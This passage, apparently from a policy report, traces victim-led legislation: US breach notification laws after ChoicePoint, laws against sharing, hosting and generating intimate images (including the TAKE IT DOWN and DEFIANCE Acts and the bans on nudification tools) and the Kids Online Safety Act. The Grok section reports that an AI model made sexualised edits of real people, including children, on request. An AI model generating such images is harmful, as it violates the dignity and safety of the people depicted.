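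California's law started a feedback loop. It revealed victims in other states, those states passed laws of their own, and the new laws were likely to reveal more victims. The case also shows how a slow, hidden harm can become a focusing event without a death. The fraud had gone on for at least a year, but the public and policymakers learned about it in the same week because the letters went out then.

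Legislators in other states had a ready proposal to copy. Arkansas was the first to follow California, in March 2005. By 20 July, 16 states had new laws and two more had bills awaiting a governor's signature, according to DWT's *Significant Federal and State Legislative Activity Concerning Data Security, Breach Notification* (2005). Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) cites the National Conference of State Legislatures as saying that 22 states enacted laws in 2005. *Data Security* (Stevens, 2006) gives 22 as the total by December 2005, so the number of new laws may have been 21 if that total includes California.

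Bingisser counted 36 states with breach notification laws by October 2006, and Joerling counted 46 by 2010. The four without one were Alabama, Kentucky, New Mexico and South Dakota. The total was 47 in early 2015 and reached 50 in 2018. More than two thirds of the states had laws within four years of California's taking effect, while the last few took about 15 years.

### Who spoke for the victims

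Breach notification was hardly victim-led by the definition used for named laws. None of the state employees affected by the Teale breach or the 163,000 ChoicePoint victims appears to have led a campaign. The 120 legislators are a partial exception, but they were unusual victims because they could change the law themselves.

State attorneys general and campaign groups spoke for the victims instead, acting as the entrepreneurs in what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics. Pew found 26 states considering notification bills in 2005, many of them at the urging of the state attorney general. EPIC wrote to ChoicePoint asking it to give each of the 145,000 victims a copy of the information it had sold about them. EPIC had been corresponding with the company in December 2004, before the public knew about the breach.

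A drawback of relying on representatives is that 163,000 strangers cannot easily object to an exception for encrypted data, whereas a bereaved parent can object publicly when a bill changes, as Tim Remsburg did. The lack of a single story may also have been an advantage, because a law modelled on one person's experience might have covered only data brokers. California's law covered hospitals, banks, shops and the state itself.

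A law that follows one incident closely can be narrow, as happened in Georgia, where ChoicePoint was based. According to Bingisser, Georgia's statute applied only to "information brokers", businesses that collect information on people to supply it to others. A shop that lost its own customers' card numbers would not have had to tell them. Oklahoma's law at the time covered only state bodies.

In Felstiner and colleagues' sequence, a notification letter serves as the naming step, though it doesn't always succeed. In a 2011 press release, Senator Simitian cited a survey by Mulligan's former clinic at Berkeley in which 28 percent of people who had received such a letter did not understand the possible consequences. Simitian had also been trying to give officials a fuller picture of breaches. His proposal, described in the California Senate's *SB 24* (2011), required organisations to send the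 attorney general a copy of the notice when a breach affected more than 500 Californians. This requirement is closer than the letters themselves to the incident reporting in frontier AI laws, where the reports go to officials.

### The effect on identity theft

Notification could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who know about a breach can cancel cards and watch their accounts, and companies that fear embarrassment may improve their security. Simitian wanted both, and called "shame and cost" powerful motivators.

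Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, then at Carnegie Mellon University, used consumer complaints to the FTC to try to measure the laws' combined effect on identity theft. States had adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states with a new law against changes in states without one. Their 2008 draft, which Winn (2009) cites in *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible?*, found almost no discernible effect. The published version, from 2011, covered 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent.

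The effect is small and applies only to identity theft that begins with a breach, not to theft from a wallet or a letterbox. But the method may underestimate it. ChoicePoint sent letters to people in states that had no law, so the comparison states received some of the benefit too. A company that secures its database because of California's rules also protects its customers everywhere. Notices may also lead people to report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

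Winn doubts that the incentive for companies is strong. No agency audited them for unreported breaches, so many could expect to get away with staying silent. Companies that reported a breach got no credit for protecting the data well. Encryption would have exempted them from the duty to notify, but Winn cites a survey of 60 American organisations in which only 7 percent encrypted sensitive data from end to end.

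### Why the duty spread but stayed thin

The duty to notify is both weak and easy to pass because it does not require a state to set up a regulator, write technical standards or decide how much security is enough. Winn suggests that notification may have been the broadest computer security law that could pass in America at the time, but argues that it works properly only alongside other rules, such as minimum security standards or fixed damages for a breach.

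Most states copied California's list of what counts as personal information, and that list has gaps. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the search records of more than 650,000 subscribers. The records had no names attached, so under most states' laws they were not personal information, even though a careful reader could have identified some of the subscribers. Bingisser reports that AOL had no duty to notify the subscribers.

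Many states also added an exception that California had not made. Connecticut, for example, did not require notice if an investigation found that the breach would probably not harm anyone. Supporters argue that unnecessary letters cost money and worry people needlessly. The drawback is that the company that would have to send the letters makes the judgement, often before it knows who took the data or why. Illinois rejected the exception and passed one of the strictest laws over the opposition of its chamber of commerce and bankers' association.

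#### The difficulty of suing

People who received a notification letter could often do little with it in court. Their data had been stolen, but in most cases nobody had used it yet, and those who did suffer identity theft could rarely prove which of several breaches had caused it.

Winn lists early cases that failed for this reason. In *Pisciotta v. Old National Bancorp* (2007), a federal appeals court held that an increased risk of identity theft was not a harm for which customers could recover damages. In another 2007 case, against the mortgage company Litton, the court accepted that the company had broken its duty of care to its customers, but held that paying for credit monitoring was not an injury. In a case about computers stolen from TriWest, a military health contractor, the appeals court let a man whose identity had been stolen continue with his claim, on circumstantial evidence,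 but not the people who had paid to monitor their credit.

A related obstacle is standing, the rule that anyone suing in federal court must show an actual injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a terrorism list. The Supreme Court held that people whose false reports the bureau had never sent to a third party could not claim damages, because a risk of future harm alone was not enough. Lower courts have disagreed about how this applies to stolen data, particularly when criminals have already misused some of it.

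In the dispute sequence, the notification laws helped victims name the harm and sometimes blame someone for it, but did little to help them claim a remedy. Public enforcers could do more. In 2006 ChoicePoint settled the FTC's charges by agreeing to pay $10 million in penalties and $5 million in redress, and to run a security programme with outside audits every two years until 2026. The breach laws imposed no such preventive duties, and the FTC obtained them for only one company, under older laws on credit reporting and deceptive business practices. In 2004 California added a general duty to keep personal data reasonably secure, in a separate law.

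#### Why Congress did not follow

A national law looked likely in 2005. Senator Dianne Feinstein already had a proposal based on California's law, and the law firm DWT expected Congress to act that year or the next. By July there were two bipartisan bills in the Senate and a draft in the House.

These proposals went further than the state laws in some respects. One of the Senate bills, from Arlen Specter and Patrick Leahy, would have required security programmes and a year of credit monitoring for victims, and made it a crime to deliberately conceal a breach. But it would have let a company skip the notices if a risk assessment, in consultation with law enforcement, found little danger. The other Senate bill would have counted an incident as a breach only if it created a reasonable risk of identity theft. All three proposals included preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state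 law.

Businesses wanted a federal law mainly because it could preempt state laws. Proskauer, another law firm, reported that corporate lobbyists supported a single national standard to replace the growing patchwork of state rules. A federal law without preemption would have given companies one more set of rules to follow. But for consumer groups and attorneys general, a federal law with a higher threshold for notification could be worse than none, because California's stricter rule already protected many people outside California whenever a company chose to notify everyone. This conflict probably explains much of the deadlock, and it got harder to resolve as more states passed laws that Congress would have to override.

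Regan (2009) notes that committees in both chambers approved bills in later sessions, and that the House passed one covering federal agencies. Congress enacted rules for particular sectors, but no general law. By then companies had adapted to the state rules, and the victims, who had never organised, could not force a compromise.

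## Image-based abuse: from punishing the sharer to binding the platform

Image-based abuse is making or sharing intimate images of a person without their consent, including images generated by AI. Its victims organised, unlike the people whose data ChoicePoint sold, even though speaking in public could lead more strangers to look for their pictures. The first laws these victims won punished whoever shared an image. A later law requires websites to take images down, and the newest laws ban software that creates them.

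### Renaming "revenge porn"

From about 2009, intimate pictures of Holly Jacobs, then a doctoral student in Florida, spread across the internet. Jacobs accused a former boyfriend of posting them and found that no Florida law clearly made that a crime. She started a website called End Revenge Porn in 2012 and founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI) in 2013. Two law professors worked with her, Mary Anne Franks of the University of Miami and Danielle Citron, then at the University of Maryland. Almost from the start, the campaign therefore had both a surviving victim and people who could draft a bill.

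Their first task was what Felstiner and colleagues call naming. The popular term, "revenge porn", suggests that the victim provoked revenge and that a private picture is entertainment. In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), Citron and Franks used "nonconsensual pornography" instead. In Britain, the law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley later proposed "image-based sexual abuse", which also drops the word "pornography".

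The name affects how people draft the offence. If the wrong is revenge, it seems natural to make prosecutors prove a vengeful motive, but motive is irrelevant if the wrong is the lack of consent. The model statute that Franks wrote for CCRI in 2013 is based on consent. It criminalises knowingly disclosing a sexually explicit image of an identifiable person while knowing that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignoring the possibility that they did not. It exempts images that people made voluntarily in public or commercial settings, and disclosures in the public interest, such as reporting a crime.

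### Fifty states in twelve years

CCRI kept a running count of the states with a criminal offence.

| When | States with an offence | Latest to join |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2013 | 3 | New Jersey, Alaska and Texas were the first |
| End of 2015 | 26 | |
| Mid-2017 | 38 | |
| 2021 | 48 | |
| June 2024 | 49 | Massachusetts |
| May 2025 | 50 | South Carolina |

States criminalised image-based abuse at close to the pace of breach notification laws, which about three quarters of them also passed within about four years. The reasons were partly the same. Legislators had a text to copy, and a new offence needs no regulator and very little money. The burden also fell on individual wrongdoers, who have no trade association to oppose it.

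Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and it overrides conflicting state law. In 2018 Congress made an exception for sex trafficking through a law known as FOSTA, but not for intimate images. A state could therefore prosecute the person who uploaded an image but could do little about the site that hosted it. Federal regulators could do slightly more. In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission used its general power over unfair business practices to sue EMP Media for disclosing people's intimate images and personal information without consent, a case that the FTC (2026) still cites in its letters to platforms.

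Several large platforms, including Reddit, Twitter and Google's search engine, began voluntarily removing such images in 2015. Victims who had taken the pictures themselves owned the copyright, so they could also file a copyright complaint. Neither route helped much against a site whose operators wanted to keep the images up.

### Motive or consent

These laws differ in breadth mostly because some require proof that the sharer meant to harass or distress the victim, while others require proof only that the victim did not consent.

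| Law | What prosecutors must prove about motive or harm | Covered faked images at first? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2004 | Nothing | No |
| California, 2013 | Intent to cause serious emotional distress, and actual distress | No |
| Illinois, 2015 | Nothing | No |
| Vermont, 2015 | Intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce | No |
| England and Wales, 2015 | Intent to cause distress | No |
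| England and Wales, 2023 | Nothing, for the basic offence | Yes |
| US federal law, 2025 (images of adults) | Intent to cause harm, or actual harm | Yes |

Requiring proof that the sharer meant to cause distress excludes many cases, because people also share intimate images for money, to impress friends or because they find it funny. In a 2017 CCRI survey of about 3,000 American adults, roughly one in twenty admitted sharing an intimate image without consent, and 79 percent of those said they had not meant to hurt the person. They had an obvious reason to say that, and juries can infer intent from what someone did. But a prosecutor would still struggle to prove that a man meant to cause distress if he posted pictures to a private group and hoped the woman would never find out.

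Civil liberties groups and publishers argued that the offence would be too broad without a motive requirement. After Arizona passed a consent-based offence in 2014, the ACLU sued on behalf of booksellers, publishers and photographers, who feared prosecution for selling books with newsworthy nude photographs. The state agreed to stop enforcing the law, and in 2016 the legislature passed a new version that required intent to harm. Rhode Island's governor vetoed a bill over similar concerns that same year, and signed one with an intent requirement in 2018.

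Jacobs's state, Florida, passed one of the narrower laws. Its 2015 offence required intent to cause substantial emotional distress and applied only if someone posted the image to a website with information identifying the victim, so emailing it to a victim's employer was not an offence. California's first version left out pictures that victims had taken of themselves, which were the majority according to the campaign's own survey. The legislature fixed that a year later. As with Amy Boyer's Law, the victims' campaign prompted a bill but did not control its definitions.

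#### England and Wales change their minds

Britain's history comes close to an experiment, because Parliament tried both versions. Section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 made it an offence in England and Wales, punishable by up to two years in prison, to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without consent and with intent to cause distress. The offence did not cover ordinary pictures altered to look sexual, so it missed deepfakes, the realistic fakes that AI can now produce from a single photograph. In 2021 Parliament extended the offence to threats to share private sexual images.

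In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended making consent the test. Georgia Harrison, a television personality whose former partner went to prison in 2023 for sharing a film of them without her consent, campaigned for the change. The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced section 33 with a basic offence of sharing an intimate image, real or faked, without consent or a reasonable belief in it. Intent to cause distress remained as one ground for a more serious offence with a longer sentence. This two-level structure addressed the concern about treating thoughtless sharers like vindictive ones. Parliament had taken eight years to reach roughly the position of CCRI's 2013 model.

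Legislators next criminalised making an image. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the offences in more than a dozen jurisdictions. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the law of England and Wales has also covered people who create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or who ask another person to create one. South Korea goes further and can imprison people for up to three years for buying, keeping or watching sexually explicit deepfakes. Ireland's main offence, by contrast, still requires intent to cause harm or recklessness about causing it. It comes from Coco's Law, which Jackie Fox won after the death of her daughter Nicole, known as Coco.

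### What American courts made of the laws

The obvious legal threat to these laws was a First Amendment challenge, because they punish people for publishing real pictures. Two state supreme courts considered that challenge and reached the same result through different reasoning.

*State v. VanBuren* began when a Vermont woman sent nude photographs to a man on Facebook. Rebekah VanBuren got into his account, posted the photographs publicly and tagged the woman. In 2018 the Vermont Supreme Court upheld the statute, citing its intent requirement among other limits. The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law that restricts speech, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law drawn no wider than necessary. But in 2019 it ruled for VanBuren because prosecutors had not shown that the woman, who was no longer in a relationship with the man when she sent the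 pictures, could reasonably expect privacy.

*People v. Austin* tested an Illinois law with no motive requirement. Bethany Austin found her fiancé's messages with another woman, and nude pictures of that woman, on the couple's shared cloud account. After the engagement ended, he told relatives that Austin was to blame. She wrote to his family to give her side and enclosed four of the pictures. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law 5–2 in 2019. The majority treated it as a privacy rule, like those on medical records, and applied a more lenient test than the strict scrutiny the dissenters favored. The dissenters would have struck the law down, partly because it did not require bad intent.

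Austin is a sympathetic defendant, and critics of consent-based laws had warned about cases like hers. Yet in 2020 Minnesota's highest court, applying strict scrutiny, upheld a law whose basic offence also did not require intent to harm. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Austin's appeal the same year and has never ruled on the question. Legislators who added a motive requirement to protect their laws in court appear to have given up more than most courts would have required.

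### Two fourteen-year-olds and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress moved much more slowly than the states. Representative Jackie Speier introduced the first federal bill on sharing intimate images in July 2016, with help from CCRI. That bill and several successors failed. Meanwhile, deepfakes made the problem larger. In December 2017, Samantha Cole, then a journalist at *Motherboard*, reported on a Reddit user who was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. By 2023, teenagers could use their phones to do the same to classmates.

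In October 2023, a boy at Elliston Berry's school in Aledo, Texas, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into nudes, and sent them round on Snapchat. The same month, in Westfield, New Jersey, Francesca Mani learned that boys at her school had made such images of girls there. Both girls were 14. Mani and her mother, Dorota, first went to Congress to support a bill that Representative Joseph Morelle had proposed before either incident. Mani also campaigned for a New Jersey law on deepfakes, which the governor signed in April 2025.

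Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, went to Senator Ted Cruz. The images of her daughter had stayed on Snapchat for nearly nine months, and the company removed them only after Cruz's office intervened. That experience shaped the bill that Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in June 2024. Earlier federal bills had mostly concerned the person who shared the image, but this one would also require platforms to take content down after a valid request (a notice-and-removal duty).

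The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, too late for the House to act, and passed it again in February 2025. Melania Trump began promoting it in March, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had all endorsed it. Wilson's scheme would predict strong resistance from the few companies that bear the cost, but the large ones already had removal systems, so complying cost them less than it would cost a small competitor. The pharmacy chains had accepted the Ryan Haight Act in similar circumstances.

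#### The offence

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". When the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or that harm resulted, a compromise in the argument over motive. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. CCRI objected to an exception for people who publish images of themselves, because an abuser who also appears in the picture might try to claim it.

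#### The removal duty

The second half of the Act took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. The FTC explains that it applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and to services that publish intimate images without consent as a regular part of their business. Such a platform must:

1. Give people a clear way to ask for the removal of an intimate image that someone shared without their consent.
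2. Check whether the request is valid. It needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that they did not consent.
3. Remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request.
4. Make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

A platform that removes an image in good faith is safe from lawsuits over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but a victim cannot sue the platform.

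### The argument over 48 hours

Some of the sharpest criticism came from CCRI, which had spent more than a decade asking for a federal offence. It welcomed that part of the Act but said it could not support the removal provision. Copyright law, the obvious precedent, makes people liable for lying in a complaint and lets the person who posted the material contest its removal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard, so someone could use it to remove a news photograph, a political satire or the work of a consenting adult performer. Since a platform faces penalties for leaving an image up and none for wrongly taking one down, its safest policy is to remove whatever anybody complains about.

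Cole (2026) notes in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that free-speech advocates raised the same concern about misuse and censorship. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, added that the Act has no clear exception for encrypted messages, which a company cannot inspect without weakening the encryption. The FTC lists messaging services among those the Act covers.

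CCRI had two further objections that concern victims more directly. False complaints could overwhelm the staff who handle real ones, and the FTC might enforce the duty against companies the administration disliked while sparing its allies. The second worry grew when President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself.

Supporters replied that the burden of delay had until then fallen wholly on victims. Berry waited nine months under a system with no deadline, yet an image can reach an entire school in an afternoon, and nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copied it. They pointed out that the duty covers only intimate images, a far smaller and more recognisable class than copyright infringement, that requesters must sign their names, and that platforms can restore a picture they wrongly removed.

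That last point is strong for the typical request, where a private person asks for the removal of a nude picture of themselves, but weaker for the unusual requests about newsworthy material that critics have in mind. Giving posters a right to appeal after removal would have answered much of the criticism without delaying removals. Counts of requests, removals and mistakes would help settle how often people abuse the removal process, but the Act doesn't require platforms to publish them.

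### Enforcement so far

A week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of the duty. When the duty took effect, the FTC opened a website for complaints. A day later it sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC told them they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal.

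The letters show the Act's limits as well as its force. The Act doesn't prohibit nudify tools. A company could apparently comply by adding a request form and deleting images on demand, and keep generating them, although users who published the results would still be committing a crime. The letters also don't include a formal finding that any of the 12 had violated the Act.

The FTC does not appear to have sued any platform over this duty by early December 2026, so the duty has not yet been tested in court. In September the agency was still explaining to the public how to complain about a company that misses the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Six months is not long for a federal investigation, and the threat of penalties may have been enough to make the big platforms comply.

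The Act's criminal half has been used more. James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, received 15 years in September 2026. Cole reports that his devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI, and that he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Most of the sentence presumably reflects those other crimes, since the Act's own maximum prison terms are two and three years. But Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes, so the Act let prosecutors charge conduct that state law did not clearly cover.

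### A right to sue, stuck in the House

The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves victims dependent on a prosecutor or the FTC. In the dispute sequence, it helps them blame someone but not claim, and the DEFIANCE Act is meant to add that step. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks the bill, it would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue people who knowingly made or shared it, who asked for a copy and got one, or who kept one in order to pass it on. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored that possibility. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym. The bill extends to deepfakes a right to sue that Congress created in 2022 for real images.

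The first version of the bill appeared in January 2024, days after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The Senate passed it that July, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed the current version on 13 January 2026, and it has been pending in the House since. Paris Hilton, who has said that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, as CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake* (2026) reports.

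Opposition to the bill on its merits is hard to find. Senator Cynthia Lummis argued in 2024 that the earlier version was too broad and could expose platforms to many lawsuits even when they tried to remove deepfakes. But the Center for Democracy & Technology, which often objects to internet regulation, endorsed that version because it thought the effect on valuable speech would be minimal. OpenAI supports the current bill. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, blames only the Speaker's refusal to schedule a vote. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Republican leaders held the bill back to deny its House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a success before a possible run for president. If that report is right, the bill has popular victims, a ready text and hardly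 any opponents, and lacks only the political stream in Kingdon's theory. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Grok and the bans on nudification tools

Around the start of 2026, Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, began editing photographs of real people, including children, at X users' request to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. The technology blog Techdirt reports that Musk at first joined in by asking Grok for such a picture of himself, and later warned that people who misused the tool would face consequences. Victims have since sued xAI, which has also sued a user.

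The episode fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than most technology harms do. It was sudden, it happened on one platform, and the public and policymakers saw it at the same time because Grok posted its replies publicly. It immediately sped up existing proposals. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate within about two weeks. The British government had announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, just before the scandal, and a Minnesota bill dated from early 2025.

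#### Minnesota

The Minnesota bill came from victims. In 2024 a group of women there, including Molly Kelley, discovered that a man they knew had used a website to make sexual deepfakes of more than 80 women. Minnesota had already outlawed sharing such images, but there was no evidence that he had shared them, so he had apparently committed no crime. The women and State Senator Erin Maye Quade therefore directed the bill at the tool used to make the images.

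Their bill passed the state senate unanimously and the house with one vote against, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), and the governor signed it in May 2026. The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue.

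xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a litigation tracker, records that the trial judge refused to block it, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so neither court has yet explained whether the ban violates the First Amendment. Techdirt, which condemns the apps, nonetheless called the law badly drafted and "ridiculously overbroad".

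#### The European Union and Britain

The EU added its ban to the AI Act through the "digital omnibus", a package meant mainly to simplify and postpone other AI rules. Like the spending bill that included Amy Boyer's Law, the package was already going through the legislature when the issue came up. The final vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), but members were voting on the whole package, so the figures are weak evidence of opposition to the ban itself. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

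Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes its terms. It covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it.

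Organisations that merely use an AI system are liable only if they use it for that purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

The second situation matters most for general-purpose models. A site that advertises undressing women is easy to identify, but Grok was built for many uses. The European text would require a company in xAI's position to defend its safeguards. xAI told the American appeals court that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections", and a European regulator could test that claim.

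Britain chose to criminalise making or supplying nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police guidance on the new sections of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 that cover these offences.

### How long each step took

| Step | Harm | First bill aimed at it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's sharing offence | Jacobs's pictures, about 2009 | 2013 | Law in 2015 |
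| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Berry and Mani, October 2023 | June 2024 | Law in May 2025, removal duty in May 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Taylor Swift deepfakes, January 2024 | January 2024 | Passed the Senate in 2024 and 2026, no House vote |
| Minnesota's tool ban | Kelley and others, 2024 | Early 2025 | Law in May 2026, on hold since October |
| EU tool ban | Grok, around New Year 2026 | 2026 | Final parliamentary vote in June 2026, in force in December |

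The first interval seems to have shrunk from about four years to a year or less. Part of that reduction is real, because campaigners now had contacts, model texts and a name for the problem, but much of it depends on where the count starts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came 19 months after the incidents in Aledo and Westfield, about seven and a half years after the first reports of deepfake pornography, and nearly nine years after the first federal bill on intimate images. Berry and Mani joined a process that had been stuck in Congress for years and helped to finish it.

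### Did the narrow laws add up?

Almost every law in this history is narrow, but together they cover many more people and companies than the first ones did. In 2013 the typical offence covered an ex-partner who shared a real picture out of spite. By the end of 2026, laws in one place or another cover people who share an image for any reason, people who make or request one, the platforms that host it and the companies that supply the software. Each extension followed a case that the existing rules had missed. For example, Kelley's acquaintance had not shared any images, and Berry's pictures were fake and the company hosting them had no deadline for removing them.

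No single country has all of these rules, however, so a list drawn from several countries makes the law look more complete than it is for any one victim. The United States requires platforms to remove the images, but it has no federal ban on the tools and no federal right to sue over deepfakes. The EU has banned the tools, but its member states have until June 2027 to meet its minimum standards on the crime of sharing deepfakes, according to Bailie.

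The rules have also moved partly from responding to harm towards preventing it. The sharing offences and the removal duty apply only once an image exists, while the European ban requires safeguards before anyone is hurt. Regulators decide which safeguards are adequate, so the ban sets a general standard, as broad rules do, but for only one kind of harm.

The laws have expanded least in the kinds of harm they cover. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so it would not generally reach a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, the kind of image that made Grok notorious. Some legislators are now trying to go beyond intimate images. A bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced in June 2026 would require platforms to remove any AI-generated likeness that the person had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*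 (2026). Denmark has prepared similar rights under copyright law for people's own faces and voices.

Britain has passed more of these narrow laws than most countries and is still finding gaps. On 2 December 2026 it asked for evidence on abuse that they may not cover. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) gives the example of someone reposting an ordinary photograph from a woman's social media account with degrading comments. The picture is real and she is fully dressed, so an offence defined by intimate images does not apply.

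## The Kids Online Safety Act and the dispute over a duty of care

Lawmakers addressed image-based abuse one prohibition at a time. American parents whose children died after being harmed through social media have asked Congress to impose a duty of care, a broader legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms. Their bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but was still not law in early December 2026.

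### From leaked research to a bill

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company, including research on Instagram, which Facebook owns. According to one 2019 slide, the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most other problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

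Haugen testified in October to a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. The two senators introduced KOSA in February 2022, about five months after the first documents appeared. The leak tied a slow and scattered harm to a specific date, as the ChoicePoint letters had done for data theft. It also suggested that the company knew about the problem, which made its position harder to defend in public, as happened to Goldman Sachs after Senate investigators read its emails.

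Maurine Molak's 16-year-old son David killed himself in January 2016 after other teenagers bullied him online. The next year, Texas passed David's Law, which addresses cyberbullying among school pupils. Molak later co-founded Parents SOS, a group of bereaved parents, and by August 2026 had flown to Washington more than 20 times to work on the Kids Online Safety Act, according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*.

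The parents made sure that legislators saw them. At a hearing in January 2024 they held up photographs of their children, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, stood up and apologised to them. CT Mirror's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that dozens of people at a rally in Washington in May 2026, including bereaved mothers, chanted "Mark it up" at Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee had to approve the bill. The parents also took part in negotiations over the bill's wording, often alongside Fairplay, a child advocacy group, and over four years some of them effectively became professional advocates.

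### How the duty would work

The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), the version that Blackburn introduced in May 2025, protects people under 17. It would apply to social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. These companies would have to "exercise reasonable care" in creating and using any design feature, to prevent and mitigate seven groups of harms:

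- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
- depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose them from objective symptoms and they are related to compulsive use
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use
- physical violence, or online harassment severe enough to affect a major part of a minor's life
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, cannabis, alcohol or gambling
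- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

Suppose a photo app offers a filter that slims users' faces. Under the bill, the filter is a design feature if it encourages minors to use the app more often or for longer. The bill lists such filters as an example, along with infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. The duty then applies if a reasonable person would agree that the company could have foreseen a listed harm, such as eating disorders, and that the filter contributes to it.

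The bill does not define reasonable care. In ordinary negligence law, courts compare the likelihood and seriousness of a harm with the burden of preventing it. A company that tested the filter, found that it made some girls' eating disorders worse and still switched it on by default would have trouble defending itself. Internal research like Haugen's slides would help prove that the harm was foreseeable, but a company might respond by doing less research.

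The FTC would enforce the duty of care. Under the version the Senate passed in 2024, state attorneys general could enforce other parts of the bill but not this duty, and parents could not sue under it.

#### What a company has to know

The bill also requires specific safeguards, such as limits on who can contact a minor and an option to turn off personalised recommendations. A company owes these only to users it "knows" are minors, so who gets them depends on the knowledge standard, the legal test for what counts as knowing.

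A 12-year-old might enter a false birth year and then post about starting seventh grade. Under an "actual knowledge" standard, the company has an obligation only if it knew the child's age. A "willful disregard" standard also covers a company that thought the user was very probably a child and deliberately avoided finding out. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that a "should have known" standard covers a company that would have found out with reasonable diligence. The Senate bill uses a fourth phrase, "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", which is probably close to "should have known".

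The duty of care concerns the design of features that minors are likely to use, so a company could breach it without knowing any particular user's age.

### How critics changed the text

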